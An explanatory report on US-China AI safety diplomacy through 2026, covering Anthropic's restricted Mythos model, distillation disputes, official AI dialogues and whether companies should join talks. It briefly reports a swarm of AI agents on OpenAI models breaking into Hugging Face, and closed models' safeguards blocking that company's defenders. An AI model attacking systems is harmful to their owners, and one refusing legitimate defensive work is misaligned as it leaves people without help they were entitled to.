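The October 2025 round of the digital-economy dialogue came closer to a meeting of businesses, since people from industry took part. But according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025), it covered the digital economy as a whole, including semiconductors, rather than the safety of frontier models. The clearest case of company staff from both countries attending the same event on frontier model safety remains the public forum in Hong Kong in December 2023.

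### American limits on Chinese access

The American companies also tightened restrictions on Chinese access to their products. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models in mainland China, though developers there had long reached them through foreign servers and resellers. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking requests from China to its API, which lets other companies' software use its models. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies more than half owned by firms from China or other countries it doesn't serve, wherever they operate.

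These limits hinder safety talks as well as sales. American researchers who doubt a Chinese developer's safety claims can usually download the model and test it, because Chinese companies release almost all their models openly. Chinese researchers can't easily check Anthropic's claims this way.

The gap became a diplomatic matter in 2026. On 7 April Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown weaknesses in software and that the company would not release the model to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their systems first. By July, according to MacCarthy and Schonander, the programme covered 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese.

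A representative of a Chinese think tank cornered Anthropic officials at a closed meeting in Singapore and pressed them for access to Mythos, according to Telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, a summary of a story in *The New York Times*. The company refused. The request alarmed officials at the White House National Security Council. Unnamed American officials told the newspaper that Beijing had almost certainly approved it, but nobody has published evidence for that claim.

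The Singapore meeting is the closest known successor to the Geneva talks. Carnegie hosted it as a private Track II dialogue, and Anthropic staff and Chinese experts attended. As in Geneva, the Chinese side included an institution that may have been speaking for the state, and no account mentions a Chinese AI company taking part. The public learned of the meeting from a newspaper.

The request was not unreasonable, since Chinese banks and hospitals run much of the same software as American ones, and a weakness that Mythos finds can hurt them too. But a model that finds weaknesses for defenders also finds them for attackers, and Anthropic would have had no way to check how a Chinese institution used it. Critics of the Geneva talks objected that company staff might accidentally disclose something. In Singapore the staff seem to have disclosed nothing, but the White House was still alarmed. An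 employer might well decide after this that the next such invitation is not worth the trouble.

Anthropic soon lost some of its control over who could use its models. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards that block sensitive questions about cyberattacks and biology. Three days later the US government ordered it to restrict foreign access to both models, and Anthropic withdrew Fable altogether. The government later lifted the controls on Fable but, as of mid-July, allowed only approved American users to use the more capable Mythos 5. MacCarthy and Schonander think access for Chinese institutions should stay off the agenda of official talks because it is "politically radioactive", a phrase they take from the industry analyst Paul Triolo.

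Chinese models have remained open to Americans. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, later told the UN Security Council that his staff had tried to defend the company with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked them. They used an open Chinese model instead, Roytburg (2026) reported in the Fortune article *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. They could do this without asking the Chinese developer, so it was hardly contact between companies.

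### The distillation dispute

The most bitter argument between American and Chinese AI companies is about distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. If the stronger model belongs to another company, the developer gets some of the benefit of that company's research for the price of the queries. Developers often distill their own expensive models to make cheap versions, but the dispute is about distilling a competitor's model in breach of the competitor's terms.

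In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this on an industrial scale. According to Agent Phenomenology's *China AI Daily Brief* (2026), an automated digest that relays a TechCrunch story, Anthropic counted more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of the exchanges, mostly on programming and the use of software tools, and Moonshot for 3.4 million. When a new version of Claude came out, MiniMax switched around half its traffic to it.

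DeepSeek's share was small, about 150,000 exchanges, but it is the most relevant to the Geneva meetings. The digest describes part of it as a search for "censorship workarounds", which probably means ways for a chatbot to answer without breaking Chinese rules on political content. The negotiator in Geneva had hoped that experts from both countries would work on aligning models with each society's laws. If Anthropic's account is right, a Chinese company was already taking this kind of help from an American company's product.

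Outsiders can't check the figures. Anthropic can see the accounts, payments and pattern of questions, but it hasn't published enough for anyone else to trace them to a particular laboratory, and the accounts were presumably set up to hide the connection. The volume of questions alone doesn't show how much the Chinese models improved as a result.

The information-sharing among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that Bloomberg reported in April takes place through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit they founded with Microsoft in 2023. Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026) called the collaboration unusual and noted the companies' fear that imitations of their chatbots could threaten national security. In 2023 OpenAI and Anthropic had met Chinese academics to discuss cooperating on safety, but three years later they were working together against Chinese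 companies, none of which took part in the information-sharing.

The US government then took up the companies' complaint. Laurie Chen reported for Reuters in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (2026) that the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had accused Moonshot in June of distilling Anthropic's Fable to help build its K3 model. Fable went on public sale on 9 June and public sales stopped on 12 June, so Moonshot would have had to work very fast or get access some other way.

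On 8 September three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" that the Chinese government was probably aware of. The six include DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). China called the accusation groundless. Alibaba had attended the British summit in November 2023 alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere.

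Anthropic's engineers seem unlikely to explain their training methods to Moonshot's engineers while Anthropic accuses Moonshot of stealing the results, and at the moment a lawyer on either side would probably stop the conversation. Yet the accused firms have the most to contribute on one safety question. A model trained on another model's answers can pick up the other model's abilities without its safeguards, some of which sit outside the model and never appear in the answers. Both sides would be interested in whether this happens in practice and what a developer can do about it.

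### The governments return to AI in 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and he and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue on AI. The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance* quotes the Chinese foreign ministry's confirmation, which did not specify the dialogue's subjects. According to AI Safety in China, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks and wanted them to stop powerful models from reaching "non-state actors" such as criminals and terrorists.

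They took four months, and in the meantime unofficial people did a good deal of the work. Chen reported on 4 September that Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive and co-chair of a Track II dialogue on AI, was sounding out Chinese counterparts on American proposals. An unofficial figure who carries a government's proposals is much closer to a back channel in the strict sense than anything the negotiator described in Geneva, where the White House reportedly knew about the talks but had no further role. Mundie's career connects this channel to the industry, but he no longer works for Microsoft, and nobody has said that he represents it.

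Officials and experts also discussed AI guardrails at a Track 1.5 meeting in Beijing in late August, according to the former Australian prime minister Kevin Rudd, who was there. It is unknown whether any company attended.

Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. They met at the headquarters of JPMorgan Chase, the only company visibly involved. The two governments had planned a conversation devoted to AI, but according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), they held their first AI dialogue within the eighth round of their trade consultations, which also covered tariffs. Singer and the Brookings writers had wanted AI safety kept separate from bargaining over chips, which is harder when AI is part of trade talks.

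The Americans proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. By the end of Xi's visit to Washington later that week, the proposal had become an agreement to set up a communication channel. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported the agreement, along with a promise to speed up work on military crisis communications. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that the next round would take place in November.

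The two governments announced the dialogue in almost the same words, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. The White House called it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for the technology, while the Chinese text called it an "AI Dialogue". According to CBS News, the White House said the two leaders had agreed on the American term. Trump was unenthusiastic about the substance. On the day of the summit, Roytburg reported, he wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same.

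Neither text mentions companies, even though companies would often be the first to know about an incident. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running on OpenAI's models, and OpenAI had the records that could show whether anyone had told them to do it. If the target had been a Chinese platform, Washington would have needed OpenAI's help to tell Beijing anything reliable.

*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, the body behind the digital-economy dialogue, that he expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The Geneva participants could have offered each other something similar, and in the United States the companies do much of this testing themselves.

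Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The setting was friendly, but *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) also mentions new American restrictions on advanced chips and the sudden resignation of Nvidia's chief executive over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. These events are unlikely to have made American technology executives keener on private meetings with Chinese counterparts.

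Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. If so, they have widened the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. It is unclear by how much, because AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him speaking first of "any military decisions" and then, more narrowly, of "major military actions". He also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were already using.

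The governments had promised a separate AI round for November, but no report of it has surfaced. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. No one has reported AI companies from both countries attending the same official meeting between 2023 and early December 2026.

### Whether companies should take part

The most direct proposal for involving companies came from the US government. According to one of Chen's unnamed sources, it floated the idea of asking American and Chinese AI laboratories to "police themselves" and share information to prevent cyberattacks that use AI. Companies that accuse one another of theft would tell each other about attacks as they happened. This would go well beyond the Geneva talks, which were occasional and did not include the Chinese laboratories.

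Cybersecurity is a sensible place to try. Competing banks already warn one another about fraud, because a criminal who succeeds at one will try the next. An AI company could warn others that somebody was using a certain trick to make a model write malicious code. But a warning can also reveal that the sender's model is good at writing malicious code, which is the kind of disclosure Guest and Williams worried about.

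The proposal to let companies police themselves also did not fit well with what the Chinese side wanted. Singer told Reuters that Chinese officials were concerned about whether the United States regulated its most advanced models enough, and self-policing seems unlikely to ease that concern. A blog with links to Chinese state media had insisted that any limits on frontier AI should apply equally to both countries' models. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote that China would not accept compliance frameworks defined by the United States alone, according to a summary in AI Safety in China. The proposal does not appear in what the two governments published after the September talks, and it is unclear whether the Americans dropped it or the Chinese rejected it.

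Singer recommends a supporting role for companies. He wants the two governments to compare how they test models for extreme risks, including how they organise "red teams", groups that try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the problem. He opposes either side explaining the prompts it uses to extract sensitive data from a model, or sharing the specialised knowledge in fields like biology that developers feed into models.

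An official can easily reveal something dangerous without noticing. Describing how many people sit on a red team, how long they work and how they grade the answers is fairly harmless, but reading out the question that finally got a model to explain a step in making a pathogen is dangerous. The company that built the model knows which details are dangerous, so it can review the American delegation's notes beforehand. However, it might also label a merely embarrassing detail as dangerous to protect itself.

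Under this plan, an American company advises its own government and does not have to meet a Chinese one. MacCarthy and Schonander give companies an even smaller role. They want regular contact between technical experts from government agencies on both sides. The two sides would share their methods without bargaining, and each would decide for itself what to adopt. Triolo, by contrast, wants "real cyber, AI, intelligence, and lab-level expertise" in the room, which would be difficult to arrange without people who work at the companies or recently left them.

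The disagreement is about how much the governments know. If officials can test frontier models themselves, they can compare findings with their Chinese counterparts without involving the companies. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* is doubtful, arguing that unless agencies can evaluate models and act on the findings, an endorsement by two presidents "produces a channel rather than a process". In the United States, a June 2026 executive order set up voluntary reviews of new models before release, but as of early September the government had not published the criteria. Until the agencies have more experience, American officials will depend on companies for much of what they could usefully say.

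The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have spoken about China without asking to join talks. On 23 September 2026, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei both addressed the UN Security Council, three years after Anthropic's Jack Clark did. According to Roytburg, Amodei wanted countries to begin with small agreements that all could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then develop ways to verify each other's promises, and later build a worldwide alert system. Altman asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents and said OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again.

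Eleven days earlier, Amodei had published an essay saying that a Chinese lead in AI would "pose grave danger for the US and the world", Lim and Kok report. Wanting rules that bind a rival is consistent with wanting to stay ahead of it, and American presidents wanted both during the Cold War. But a Chinese official could reasonably suspect that the rules are meant to preserve the American lead. Roytburg makes a related point about the companies' motives, that a few rich companies can most easily afford extensive testing and verification.

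Chinese experts say little about companies in this debate. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's security centre proposed exchanges on safety testing, joint exercises and shared terminology. Her centre has done much of this with Brookings for years. AI Safety in China collected her views and those of other Chinese experts in May, and none of them asked for company staff to attend. They may assume that the government will bring in whomever it needs.

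Lim and Kok nevertheless listed the lack of private-sector involvement as one of the main gaps in the September arrangement. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, told them that the alert system would do little to reduce competition, because "companies on both sides will be pressing for an advantage".
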